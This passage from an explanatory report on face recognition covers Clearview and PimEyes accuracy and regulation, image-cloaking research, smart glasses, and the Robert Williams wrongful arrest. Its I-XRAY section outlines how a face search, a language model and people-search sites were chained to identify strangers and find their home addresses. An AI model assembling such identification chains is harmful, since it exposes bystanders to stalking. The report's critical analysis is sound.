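The panel said it had used the "same basic methodology" as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which in 2018 used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 of the members. But the two tests measured different errors. The ACLU tested whether the software would match people to photographs of strangers. Clearview's panel searched a gallery that already contained the legislators, so it tested whether the software could find them.

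The ACLU of Florida objected that police will also search for people whose photographs are not in the gallery, and that the panel's test did not show how often Clearview would return a stranger's photograph in those cases. Legislators are also unusually easy to find, because the web has many clear portraits of them. The panel's report does not mention removing copies of the submitted photographs from the gallery, so some searches may have found the same picture again.

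The results from NIST are better evidence. Clearview first entered the one-to-one test in 2021, although police use its product for one-to-many searches. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle*, Ton-That explained that NIST required companies to pass the first test before entering the second. In November 2021, Clearview announced that it had scored 99.86% in the one-to-many test with 1.6 million photographs. It also came second in the world on the difficult pictures from immigration kiosks. In Techdirt's *Clearview's Facial Recognition AI One Of The Best In The Business* (2021), even a fierce critic accepted that the algorithm was competitive.

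However, Clearview now claims a gallery about 44,000 times as large as the one in that test. The threshold in Neurotechnology's largest NIST test corresponded to about one false match in four billion comparisons. At that rate, a search of 70 billion faces would return about 17 false matches on average. Clearview may use a stricter threshold, but its accuracy claims do not include a false match rate for its own gallery, so outsiders cannot tell how many wrong faces a typical search returns.

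Some searches find nothing. A user named Williams told BuzzFeed News that he had tried the software with his personal photographs and got no matches. The people in them may not have been in the gallery, or the threshold may have excluded them.

### Solved cases and missing success rates

Clearview claims to have helped solve thousands of cases, including abductions, drug trafficking and sexual offences. Ekeland cited a Canadian media report that the FBI had tripled its ability to identify child abusers and their victims. Ukrainian agencies had used Clearview to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers by November 2023, and a deputy minister called it the country's "secret weapon".

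Police have very likely solved some crimes with the service. The British tribunal saw examples of successful searches, including one that helped the authorities detain a wanted person who had posted their travel plans. But the larger totals are hard to check. Techdirt wrote that police agencies had repeatedly contradicted Ton-That's accounts of how Clearview had helped them. Ekeland cited only a Twitter post for the FBI claim.

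Clearview has not published the share of searches that lead to a correct identification. It would struggle to calculate this figure because it designed the service so that it can't see clients' results. The published totals aren't enough to work it out either. Ton-That said that US police had made about a million searches by March 2023, but one case may involve a single search or dozens.

In June 2022, Ton-That wrote in *Response from Clearview AI* that the company knew of no wrongful arrest resulting from its technology. Clearview's inability to see search results weakens this assurance, because it would learn of such an arrest only if the police, a defendant or a reporter disclosed it. Mistakes can also do harm without an arrest. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* describes search results that showed a different man and his family, and Homeland Security databases then linked those pictures to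 someone called Sant.

### Are public photographs free to index?

Clearview's basic defence is that it copies only what anyone can already see. Ekeland argued that Google and Bing also copy public pages and store them to make searches fast, and that Clearview collects far less information than they do. He also argued that search results are speech protected by the First Amendment, so any government restriction on them would have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in US constitutional law. He compared regulating a search engine to telling people which library books they could borrow.

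This argument has some force. An officer may look at a public web page without asking the people on it, and a broad ban on copying public photographs could harm archives and researchers as well as Clearview. But the defence equates looking at a page with searching by face. A person usually needs a name or other words to find a photograph with an ordinary search engine, whereas an officer using Clearview can start from the face of someone they know nothing about. Clearview makes this possible by computing face templates, which were never public.

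Critics also object that the people in the photographs did not consent. BuzzFeed News reported that Clearview had scraped Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn without permission. In early 2020, Twitter demanded that the company stop copying its pictures and delete those it had. Photographs are often posted by someone other than the person in them, as with the Carnegie Mellon participant whom PittPatt found through a friend's profile.

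Clearview also does not tell people when it adds them. Ekeland told Markey in May 2020 that the company had processed thousands of requests that year to remove people from its search results, without asking for identity documents. Such requests help only people who know about the company and think to ask. Deleting a photograph from the web may not remove it from Clearview's gallery. In the 2019 accuracy test, some source pages had disappeared or no longer contained the picture, but the gallery still had it.

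Another objection is that the gallery makes nearly everyone a potential suspect. Police portrait collections mostly contain people the police have arrested, whereas Clearview's includes people who have never had contact with the police. Critics call this a "perpetual police lineup", Fox News reported. Clearview could reply that a wider gallery also helps officers find victims and missing people, who often have no police portrait. This is one of the strongest arguments for the service.

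Ekeland also defended the public's right to search public information, but the public cannot use Clearview. Limiting it to government agencies makes it harder for stalkers to misuse, but it also keeps people from easily checking what a search of their own face would show the police.

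## PimEyes, a face search engine open to anyone

PimEyes is a website that sells face searches to the public. Its service is much like Clearview's, but users don't have to work for the police, and they can search for a stranger as easily as for themselves.

### What a search returns

The user uploads a picture, ticks a few boxes to accept the terms and sees results within seconds. According to *Face recognition for the masses*, an early account of the service, anyone can search for free, but only subscribers see the web address of each picture. As with Clearview, the address often leads to a name. Koever (2026) reported in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* that a subscription in Germany costs €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day. Someone who used them all would pay about one and a half cents per search.

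PimEyes advertises an index of more than 10 billion images. Its home page gives the accuracy as 99.5% in one place and 98% in another, with no explanation of what either figure measures. The Austrian privacy group noyb reports in its statement *No action taken against PimEyes* that paying customers can also see a probability that two pictures show the same person. If this is only a converted similarity score, users should not take it literally, because the real probability also depends on how likely the person was to be in the index.

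PimEyes has said that it does not scrape social media, according to ABC 17 News' *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool*. But *Face recognition for the masses* found social media pictures in PimEyes' results. Other websites often republish such pictures, so they could appear there even if PimEyes never scraped a social network.

A second service, FaceCheck.ID, openly markets searches for other people. On its *Reverse Image Search* page, it invites visitors to upload a photograph of someone they want to find and offers results from social media, news sites, blogs and videos, as well as mugshots and pages about sex offenders. It promotes the search as a way to vet a date or avoid criminals. A false match could do serious harm by linking an innocent person to someone else's conviction.

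### The owner and the self-search rule

PimEyes began in Poland in 2017 and later moved its registration to the Seychelles. Giorgi Gobronidze, a Georgian academic, then bought it through EMEARobotics, a company he registered in Dubai in December 2021. Star Tribune's *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate*, a reprint of a 2022 New York Times report, says he chose Dubai for its low taxes, hired a firm in Belize to handle regulatory questions and rented an office in Tbilisi, Georgia.

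The terms of service forbid "any search pertaining to other individuals", according to a letter from US Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) to Gobronidze. However, Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ‘ethical use’ of facial recognition search site* reported that Gobronidze also accepts searches for people who have consented.

PimEyes has no technical check that users are searching for themselves, according to *Face search engine PimEyes blocks searches of children's faces*. Before it started blocking searches of children's faces, the company had banned more than 200 accounts for inappropriate ones. PimEyes also blocks people who search excessively, such as 1,000 times a day, Gobronidze said, according to CPO Magazine. But a stalker may need only one search, and PimEyes now advertises unlimited daily searches on its most expensive plan.

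PimEyes could introduce a stricter check by requiring a live picture from each user, running a liveness check and comparing the face with the uploaded photo. The company would then have to collect more biometric data, and the check would block parents searching for their children and people searching with a friend's consent. It would also conflict with how PimEyes sells the service. Its website offers high-volume searches to lawyers, private investigators and security teams, whose work is mostly about other people. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre has pointed out that the premium plan offers alerts for up to 500 images or combinations of images, far more than most people need to monitor their own face.

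In 2022 the German news site netzpolitik.org quoted Gobronidze as saying that the human is the stalker, not the search engine. Users are responsible for what they do with the results, but PimEyes decides what to check before it shows those results.

### Who people search for

PimEyes promotes its search engine partly as a way to find intimate pictures posted without consent, even on pages that do not name the victim. Cher Scarlett, a software engineer, searched for her own face in 2022 and found explicit photographs from a traumatic episode in her past. Biometric Update's account of her case criticised PimEyes's removal service because pictures reappeared. Parents have also found photographs of their children that they had not known were online.

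Journalists have used PimEyes to look for fugitives. In 2023 Michael Colborne of Bellingcat, an investigative group, searched for Daniela Klette, a former member of the militant Red Army Faction who had hidden in Germany for decades. He found pictures of a woman who looked like her at a capoeira club in Berlin. Police arrested Klette in the city in February 2024 but credited a tip from the public.

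*Face recognition for the masses* reported that people on 4chan, an anonymous message board, used PimEyes to stalk women photographed in public, and that activists used it to try to identify people who had stormed the US Capitol in 2021. Two Harvard students later combined PimEyes with smart glasses.

In 2025 a group led by Dominick Skinner used PimEyes to identify at least 20 US immigration officers, some of whom had covered their faces. According to Blackburn's letter, Skinner said that the method works if at least 35% of a face is visible. Supporters of such projects want to hold officials to account, while Blackburn argued that this one endangered the officers and their families. A partly covered face gives the software less information, which makes a lookalike match more likely. If an online crowd names the wrong person, others may act on the mistake before the crowd corrects it.

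Blackburn also pointed out that a subscriber can get an alert when a new photograph of someone appears. The alert gives a victim of intimate image abuse an early warning, but a stalker could use it to learn that someone has a new employer or has moved to another city.

### Action by regulators and courts

In July 2020 Matthias Marx, a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, complained about PimEyes to Hamburg's data protection authority. The authority took more than five years to decide. According to noyb, it considered the company's conduct unlawful but only sent it an "information letter", saying that PimEyes appeared to be in Dubai and did not answer enquiries. During those years the company also claimed to be in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize.

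*No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026) reports that Marx sued the authority on 30 April 2026, with support from noyb and the club. He is asking the court to make the authority reconsider his complaint. noyb suggests that officials could freeze PimEyes' funds in Europe, order its service providers to delete data or act against Gobronidze personally. These measures might fail, but the authority has not tried them.

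Since February 2025 the EU has also banned AI systems that build face recognition databases through untargeted scraping. Germany appointed the Federal Network Agency to enforce the ban only in summer 2026. By October the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes. It can investigate on its own initiative, but it refused to tell Koever whether it was doing so, and PimEyes was still online.

Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, complained about PimEyes to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, in November 2022. The ICO opened a case but closed it in March 2023 without a formal investigation or further action. A report that London's Metropolitan Police had used PimEyes prompted Privacy International's *Joint letters to the Information Commissioner and Commissioner of the Metropolitan Police*. In July 2025, the ICO (2025) ruled that it could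 withhold its correspondence with the police about PimEyes.

People in Illinois sued PimEyes in 2023 under the state's biometric privacy law, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon immune to BIPA this time, biometric privacy suit filed against PimEyes*. According to its privacy policy, PimEyes offered no services in Illinois and had blocked data linked to people there. The Cook County State's Attorney's *Data Privacy Alert* (2024) describes a test of this claim in April 2023. Staff used a computer and a phone in Illinois to search for four residents, one of them a private citizen, and found pictures of all four.

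### Opting out

People can ask PimEyes to remove them from its results. The request form requires a photograph because PimEyes generally has no reliable list of names and must search for a person's face to find the results to hide.

The form also requires a passport or identity card, presumably to show that the request comes from the person in the photograph. The Cook County office found that PimEyes told people in its instructions to leave their name visible, but in its privacy policy to hide everything except the portrait. The office advised people to hide their name. Blackburn noted that PimEyes lets people search without showing identification, even though it requires identification to opt out.

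Opting out does not guarantee removal, according to tests reported by Michigan Public (2023). A childhood picture or a side view may not resemble the submitted photograph closely enough for the software to hide it. An opt-out may also miss pictures that PimEyes indexes later. Gobronidze told the New York Times in 2022 (reprinted in the Star Tribune) that an opt-out hides pictures that closely resemble the person at the time of the request, so people have to repeat it.

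To block future pictures, PimEyes would have to keep a template of the person's face and compare each new face with it. But Gobronidze has said the company does not keep what people submit when they opt out, according to a newspaper column quoted in Slashdot's *PimEyes 'Made a Public Rolodex of Our Faces'. Should You Opt Out?* PimEyes could probably offer a lasting block, though, because its alerts already require it to compare new pictures with a subscriber's face.

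A permanent block would therefore mean trusting PimEyes with a face template indefinitely. Companies in this business do not always protect such data. Arntz (2026) reported in *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* that ClarityCheck, another people-finding service, left a database of 9 million images exposed. Opting out of PimEyes also leaves the original web pages online and does not affect other search engines, such as FaceCheck.ID, which has its own removal form.

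### How image cloaking works

Image cloaking is meant to keep a person out of face search without the operator's cooperation. Before posting a photograph, the user runs it through a program that slightly changes the pixels. People still recognise the face, but the face matching network computes a template far from those of the person's other pictures.

Suppose, for simplicity, that templates have only two numbers, and that a new street photograph of someone has the template (0.6, 0.8) while a cloaked picture of them has (0.96, −0.28). Their cosine similarity is 0.576 − 0.224 = 0.352. If the threshold for a match is 0.5, a search with the street photograph will miss the cloaked picture.

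Shan and colleagues introduced the best-known program in *Fawkes* (2020). It uses pictures of another person as a target and looks for the smallest pixel changes to the user's photographs that move the user's template a long way towards that target. They reported at least 95% protection in their own experiments, and complete success against face recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. People had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021.

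Cherepanova and colleagues released LowKey in January 2021. It computes each cloak against several networks at once, so that the cloak depends less on the weaknesses of any one network. LowKey also tests blurred copies of the picture and penalises changes that people would notice, as described in *Ulixes* (2020).

### A fixed picture and a changing network

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes a basic weakness in both programs. Users must choose a cloak before they post a picture and cannot change it once someone has scraped the file, but the operator of a search engine can choose a network afterwards. If a new network gives the same cloaked picture from the example above a template of (0.8, 0.6), its similarity to the ordinary photograph rises from 0.352 to 0.96.

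An operator can defeat cloaking without knowing about it, by upgrading to a new network. Different networks produce incompatible templates, so the operator normally has to recompute its whole gallery from the stored pictures. Any cloak that fails against the new network then stops working on every old photograph at once.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each trial, they treated one celebrity as the user and cloaked all of that person's gallery pictures. The probes were ordinary photographs, and the system returned the name attached to the most similar gallery picture. They repeated the experiment with 20 different users and averaged the results.

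The cloaks worked fairly well against WebFace, an older network. The system named the wrong person in 55–77% of searches, compared with 8% for people without cloaks. The researchers then ran other people's pictures through Fawkes and LowKey and trained the network to give the cloaked and original versions similar templates. After this, it recognised cloaked users about as well as everyone else. A separate detector spotted cloaked pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, so it rarely raised a false alarm or missed a cloaked picture.

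Waiting for better networks also defeated these tools. The original Fawkes fooled only the network it had been designed against. An updated version from April 2021 fooled several more but failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, that the researchers had adapted for faces.

Updating the cloak did not help users who had already posted pictures, because the old pictures were enough to identify them. When half of a user's pictures had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, a network made errors in only 6% of searches, even though the new cloak could fool that network completely.

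These experiments simplified the problem by using clean, labeled collections of celebrity pictures and cloaking only one person at a time. But they required the right name to come first, whereas a PimEyes user can look through many results.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) reports that JPEG compression and image noise weaken Fawkes. This is a practical problem because many websites compress the pictures people upload. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) adds that Fawkes needs a lot of computation and that LowKey can leave visible marks.

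*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined 13 methods and showed that many researchers have also tested cloaks on the wrong input. Most of the tests shrank the whole photograph or a roughly cropped face to the size the network needs, but real systems also align the face before computing a template. Even *Protego* (2025), a cloak designed with face search engines in mind, was tested without alignment.

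Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the same cloaked files through both processes. The standard cloak in the table spreads its changes evenly over the picture, while the focused cloak concentrates them where they have the most effect. For the redesigned versions, the researchers included alignment when calculating the cloak. The percentages are the share of cloaked pictures that the network failed to match to the original.

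| Cloak | Networks | Whole photograph | Aligned face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Four from 2016–2019 | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Standard | Three newer ones | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Standard, redesigned | Four from 2016–2019 | 68.2% | 74.6% |
| Standard, redesigned | Three newer ones | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Focused | Four from 2016–2019 | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Focused | Three newer ones | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| Focused, redesigned | Four from 2016–2019 | 95.9% | 98.2% |
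| Focused, redesigned | Three newer ones | 93.0% | 83.9% |

The standard cloak failed so badly because its fine pattern depends on exactly where the software samples the picture. Moving the sampling points by half a pixel of the shrunken image cut the cloak's success against one network by 55.5 percentage points. It also did poorly on commercial systems, protecting only about 13% of pictures on Face++ and 8% on Amazon's Rekognition, compared with 72% in the whole-photograph test.

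The redesigned cloaks did much better. The focused one hid 83.9% of pictures from the newer networks, even though the researchers had computed it using only the older ones, so a newer network does not automatically defeat every cloak. The test allowed a false match rate of 1%. Searching a gallery of billions requires a stricter threshold, which would miss even more of the cloaked pictures.

But none of these networks had been trained to resist the redesigned cloaks, and such training defeated both Fawkes and LowKey in 2021. Users also can't find out which network a search engine will adopt next year.

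Even a cloak that worked forever would protect only the pictures it was applied to. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked picture in the gallery could greatly reduce a user's protection. Most people already have such pictures online, and their friends can post more. An operator could also ignore every picture posted since the first cloaking programs came out and use only older ones to match people. The researchers concluded that protecting people from face search would require legislation, and warned that cloaking could leave some people worse off by leading them to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

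## Smart glasses with face recognition

Smart glasses look like ordinary spectacles but have a small camera, microphones and speakers in the frame. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sells them under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands and links them to an app on the wearer's phone. As sold, they cannot identify a stranger by face. Two Harvard students gave a pair that ability in 2024, and in June 2026 the magazine WIRED found that Meta had put its own unreleased face recognition system in the phone app.

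### I-XRAY

The students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, called their project I-XRAY. As Nguyen and Ardayfio explain in *I-XRAY*, it worked in five stages:

1. The glasses photographed a person's face.
2. A face search engine looked for the same face online and returned the addresses of the pages it found. PimEyes worked best in the students' tests.
3. A program copied those pages, and a large language model inferred the person's name, occupation and other details from the text.
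4. A people-search site, which compiles public records and social media profiles, supplied a home address, phone number, age and relatives for that name.
5. Another service took the phone number and returned part of the person's Social Security number.

The last stage gave only the first and last of the nine digits, which leaves ten million possible numbers. The home address is more dangerous, because a stranger can use it to turn up at someone's door.

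In 2011, the Carnegie Mellon researchers' phone app could already use a photo of a face to find the person's name and predict their Social Security number. But it matched faces against photos from Facebook profiles, where the name is always in the same place. PimEyes returns all kinds of web pages, so its users normally have to open them and work out who is in the picture.

I-XRAY used a language model to read the pages that the face search found. Suppose a search returns a photograph of four runners with all their names in the caption, a company announcement that mentions two employees, and a local news story that quotes several people. A human reader would notice that one name appears on all three pages and conclude that it probably belongs to the person in the photograph. A conventional program would need separate rules for the layout of each website, whereas a language model can read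 all of them. Nguyen and Ardayfio said that the model's ability to connect a name in one article to another article made the whole process automatic.

The model uses only the pages it receives, so a wrong first match can produce a consistent profile of the wrong person, as with Clearview's InquiryIQ.

Nguyen and Ardayfio published no accuracy rate. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reports that, according to their demonstration video, they tried the system on some unsuspecting people. Such a video shows that the chain can work but not how often, because viewers do not know how many attempts failed. The closest measured result is still the Carnegie Mellon campus experiment, which used much older software and a far smaller gallery.

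The students withheld their code and said they had built I-XRAY to warn people, not for misuse. This kept the tool from people who could not build one themselves, but it would not have stopped a capable programmer, since the glasses, the search engine and the people-search site were all publicly available. The students also published links for opting out of these services and wrote that people could erase themselves from PimEyes, though the tests of its opt-out give reason to doubt that.

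Nguyen and Ardayfio argued that I-XRAY would be just as dangerous without smart glasses, because any hidden camera or discreet phone picture would do. They are right that the later stages can find the same information from those pictures. But someone using a phone usually has to hold it up and point it, which other people may notice, while someone wearing glasses only has to look. People also wear glasses all day, so they could photograph far more strangers.

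### NameTag

Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in 2021 and left the technology out of the smart glasses it launched that year. On 13 February 2026, the New York Times reported from internal documents that the company planned to add it to the glasses, possibly within the year. One memo recommended launching "during a dynamic political environment", when civil society groups would be busy with other concerns.

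The same day, EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to block the plan. EPIC announced that in April it joined more than 70 organisations in an ACLU-led open letter urging Meta to stop the plan and publicly disavow it.

On 4 June, WIRED reported that much of Meta's face-recognition system, known internally as NameTag, was already in the Meta AI app, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times. Meta had added the system's core components as early as January, but users could not turn it on. Android Authority's *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) summarises the findings.

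NameTag had three AI models for the usual steps of face matching. One detected faces in the picture from the glasses, another cropped them, and the third converted each one into a template. The app would then compare the template with a gallery on the phone and show a "Person recognised" alert if it found a match. A version from May called the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met".

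According to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, the app would also crop and index faces it did not recognise and store them on the phone, with their templates, for later processing.

EFF, a US digital rights group, examined the app without running it and confirmed that it contained the code. Each template was a list of 2,048 numbers. EFF also reported that another researcher had added a face to the app's database by hand, and that the glasses then detected this face when it came into view. The system therefore worked at least once, but one success doesn't establish how accurate it is.

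The app contained a second dormant face recognition system, which Meta had licensed from the Pentagon contractor Rank One. WIRED said the licence covered up to 10 million face templates, according to The Next Web's *Meta face recognition for its glasses came from a Pentagon contractor*.

On 5 June, the day after WIRED's report, Meta removed nearly all of the NameTag code, including the folder for unrecognised faces. A few fragments remained, such as a link meant to open a recognised person's profile. Meta did not answer WIRED's questions about why it had removed the code or whether it had planned the removal before the report.

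### Meta's reply

Meta objected to how WIRED presented its findings. Ryan Daniels, a spokesperson, said the code was "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features. He said that nothing had shipped to consumers, that Meta had made no final decision and that it was not building a central face database. He also promised full transparency if the company released anything. Andy Stone, the head of communications, later called the feature "purely exploratory". Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the reporting "incredibly misleading".

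Much of this reply is consistent with the evidence. No ordinary user could run NameTag. Software companies often put unfinished features in their apps and later abandon them, so a working prototype does not show that Meta had decided to release the feature.

Stone said before the report that "the feature does not exist", which is harder to defend. This is true only in the sense that customers could not use the feature, since the code for recognising faces was on millions of phones. Meta declined to answer ten questions from WIRED, including whether it had already created the database of face profiles, how long the app would keep unrecognised faces and whether it would ever send them to Meta's servers.

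In July Bosworth confirmed in an interview that Meta was considering face recognition for its glasses. He said the feature would recognise only people the wearer had met in person while wearing the glasses, and only if they had introduced themselves or the wearer had told the glasses to remember them. The device would keep this information encrypted. Social Media Today's *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (2026) pointed out that the company had spent the previous weeks denouncing reports of much the same plan.

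### What each design could reveal about a stranger

I-XRAY searched billions of pictures from the web, so it could give a stranger's name, job, address, phone number and relatives if a named photograph of them was online. NameTag would have searched a gallery on one phone, and with the gallery Bosworth described, it would not have named people the wearer had never met.

But Bosworth was describing a feature under consideration, and Meta never disclosed whose faces would be in the gallery for the code that WIRED found. If the gallery included people from Facebook or Instagram, a wearer could find a stranger's profile by looking at them. Three US senators had asked about this in March, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). The leftover profile link and the licence for 10 million templates are consistent with a large gallery, but neither proves that Meta planned one.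 The link could have led to a contact's profile, and the licence may simply have come in that size.

Storing a gallery on the phone limits its size, but not enough to exclude strangers. At four bytes per number, a template of 2,048 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes. Templates for a thousand acquaintances would need only 8 megabytes, while those for 10 million people would need about 80 gigabytes, most of the storage on a basic phone. Templates for a few thousand people who live or work near the wearer, many of them strangers, would fit easily.

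A small gallery also produces fewer false matches. Suppose a wearer passes 1,000 strangers a day and has 500 acquaintances in the gallery, and the false match rate is one in a million. The app would make 500,000 comparisons a day and give a false alert about once every two days. With 10 million faces in the gallery, the same threshold would produce about ten false matches for every passer-by. Meta would need a much stricter threshold, which would make the app miss more real acquaintances.

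If the app compared new faces with those in the folder of unrecognised faces, it could detect that the same unnamed stranger had passed the wearer on Monday and again on Thursday. The wearer might later learn the stranger's name and attach it to the earlier sightings. The stored pictures and templates would make both uses possible, though WIRED's findings do not show that Meta intended either.

### Blind users and bystanders

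Bosworth said blind people most often ask Meta for help knowing which of their acquaintances are in the room. They are not asking for a global database of faces, he said. He described a similar request from veterans with brain injuries, who often struggle with memory and want to know who they are talking to and how they know that person. The feature could also help people with prosopagnosia, who have trouble recognising even familiar faces.

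Bosworth has a commercial interest in presenting the feature this way, but the need is real. The senators, who strongly opposed Meta's plan, accepted that face recognition could benefit blind and visually impaired people. Reliable face recognition would make it easier for someone who cannot see who is in a room to start a conversation or notice that a friend has left.

Meta did not tell WIRED whether it was building NameTag for blind users, and Bosworth said he would use it himself to remember people at parties. The company evidently expects a much wider market. Mistakes would affect blind users more, because a sighted wearer can look at the person and reject a wrong name, while a blind wearer may have to wait until the person speaks.

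The app has to process bystanders' faces to determine whether they are the wearer's friends. EFF explained that NameTag would convert every new face in view into a template and compare it with the gallery. Even if everyone in the gallery had agreed to be in it, the wearer could still collect biometric data from everyone else in view.

These people have no practical way to consent. They do not know the wearer, may not notice the camera and cannot tell whether the app is recognising faces. The senators estimated that one wearer could scan thousands of people in a day, and argued that walking down a public street is not consent. An opt-out list would not solve this, because the glasses would have to recognise a person's face to ignore it. Someone would have to keep a template of everyone who opted out, as PimEyes would for a permanent block.

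Supporters could reply that people with good memories already recognise acquaintances in a crowd, and that a face template does a stranger little harm if the app deletes it within a second. This is a good argument for an app that immediately deletes every face it cannot match, but it does not justify keeping unrecognised faces, as NameTag was designed to do.

Acquaintances need protection too. Bosworth described a wearer adding someone by saying "this is David", and did not indicate that David would have to agree. An abusive person could add a former partner who wants to avoid them. Meta could reduce this risk by requiring people to confirm on their own phones before they are added to someone's gallery. Blind users would keep most of the benefit, but the glasses would not identify acquaintances who refused or had no suitable phone.

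### The senators' letters and new restrictions

In their March letter, Senators Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden asked Meta how it would obtain consent from bystanders, whether it tested its software for errors across demographic groups and whether it would share biometric data with the police. They requested answers by 6 April.

Markey and Wyden wrote to Meta again in late October. *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026) reported that this letter was mainly about intimate images and Meta's use of footage from the glasses to train AI. More than 70 people had sued the company, claiming that workers it hired to label data had seen their intimate pictures and videos. The senators also asked whether people could get Meta to delete biometric data the glasses had captured. They set a deadline of 25 November (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators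 send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). Meta does not appear to have replied publicly by early December.

Recordings from the glasses can lead to stalking even without built-in face recognition. Cole described a woman who received a flood of calls after a video of her appeared online with her phone number. Men who had seen the video stalked her at work. Someone had to know her number to post it, but with a face search engine, a viewer could try to identify her from the video alone.

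*Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) lists several changes Meta has made in response to complaints about the glasses. In July the head of Instagram said the platform would ban users who post videos of themselves harassing or pranking people with the glasses. In August Meta said the glasses would no longer record if the wearer covered the recording light. In September it introduced audio-only glasses. Only this last change rules out face recognition, because the audio-only glasses cannot take pictures.

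A bill proposed in Pennsylvania would require smart glasses to have a recording light and forbid users to disable it, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta's face-recognition code raises new concerns about smart glasses*. The ban would address an existing practice, since Cole reported that people had been modifying Meta's glasses for years to disable the light. But bystanders cannot tell from the light whether an app is comparing their faces with a gallery, and it gives them no way to refuse.

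A broader privacy law could deal with face recognition directly. Shortly before WIRED's report, the Massachusetts House of Representatives unanimously passed a consumer privacy bill that would let people sue companies that broke the rules. Kimery (2026) reported in *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* that by October, regulators in those places were moving from warnings to bans, investigations and privacy controls.

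Restrictions on glasses can make covert photography harder and keep face recognition out of a mass-market product. They do much less against a system like I-XRAY, because its builders could have used a phone camera without changing any later stage.

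## The arrest of Robert Williams after a wrong match

On 9 January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in his driveway, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop he had not visited since 2014. Face recognition software had matched an old driving licence photo of him to a blurry picture of the thief. Williams, who is Black, spent about 30 hours in custody. His case was the first publicly known wrongful arrest in the United States to result from a false face recognition match, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

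The most detailed account is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), from Williams's lawsuit against Detroit. It gives his side of the case, and the city later settled without admitting liability. But James Craig, then the police chief, also called the detective's work "sloppy".

### From the store camera to a name

On 2 October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. He spent two minutes inside, mostly with his back to the cameras, and wore a baseball cap that shaded his face. A salesperson talked to him face to face for about 25 seconds in good light, so the police had a better source than the video.

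The Detroit police did nothing for five months. In March 2019 a detective chose a still from the video and asked for a facial recognition search. The face was dark, turned away and partly hidden, and a quality check should have ruled the image out. But the department had no policy on facial recognition until that April, so it had no minimum standard for images used in searches. An analyst forwarded the still to the Michigan State Police, who ran the search.

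Three days later the state police sent back a report that named Williams. A ranked search normally produces a list of candidates, but the report showed only him and gave no similarity score. Detroit police never asked for the score or the other candidates, so they could not tell whether Williams had scored far above everyone else or only slightly above a dozen other men.

The report carried a prominent warning that it was only an investigative lead and did not give police probable cause, the standard of evidence they need for an arrest. Williams's expired licence photo had matched, but his newer one, also on file with the state, had not come up as a likely match. This should have raised doubts, though it did not clear him, because differences in pose or lighting can lower a score.

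### A line-up without an eyewitness

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. By then the department's intelligence unit had to check the quality of probe images and have a second examiner review each lead. These rules did not apply to earlier searches, so nobody reviewed the match with Williams.

Bussa put together a photo line-up of Williams and five other people. Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court, and none of them viewed the line-up. Bussa instead arranged for a security contractor to view it. The contractor had watched the video but had never seen the thief in person.

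Another detective had told the contractor that face recognition had produced a match. Bussa, who knew which photograph showed the suspect, stayed in the room. The contractor compared the six photographs with a still she had brought from the video, and picked Williams.

Bussa wrote the warrant request the same day. None of his supervisors was in the office, so he got approval from a sergeant in the timekeeping department who had no investigative experience. In the request, Bussa called the search result a "hit". He did not mention the poor probe image, the expired photograph or the fact that the contractor was not an eyewitness. The prosecutor and the magistrate approved the warrant in August without receiving the video.

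In September Detroit banned face recognition in non-violent theft cases, but the police department did not withdraw existing warrants. Officers arrested Williams more than three months later.

No one had checked where Williams was during the theft. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit. Bussa also thought the thief had probably robbed other shops, and the number plate police had from those thefts had no connection to Williams. After the arrest, Williams held the still up to his face, and the officers questioning him realised he was not the man in it. They said they had no authority to release him, and he spent about eight more hours in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later.

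### Why a search returns a convincing wrong face

A ranked search always returns a top candidate, so if the gallery has no photograph of the thief, that candidate is someone else.

A larger gallery also tends to contain a closer lookalike. The person closest to you in height in a room of ten may differ by a centimetre or two, but someone in a full stadium will match your height almost exactly. Florida's police face search system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a later case. At a false match rate of one in a million, searching that many images would produce about 38 false matches.

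A poor probe adds to the problem, because blur and shadow remove the details that distinguish one man from others with a similar face.

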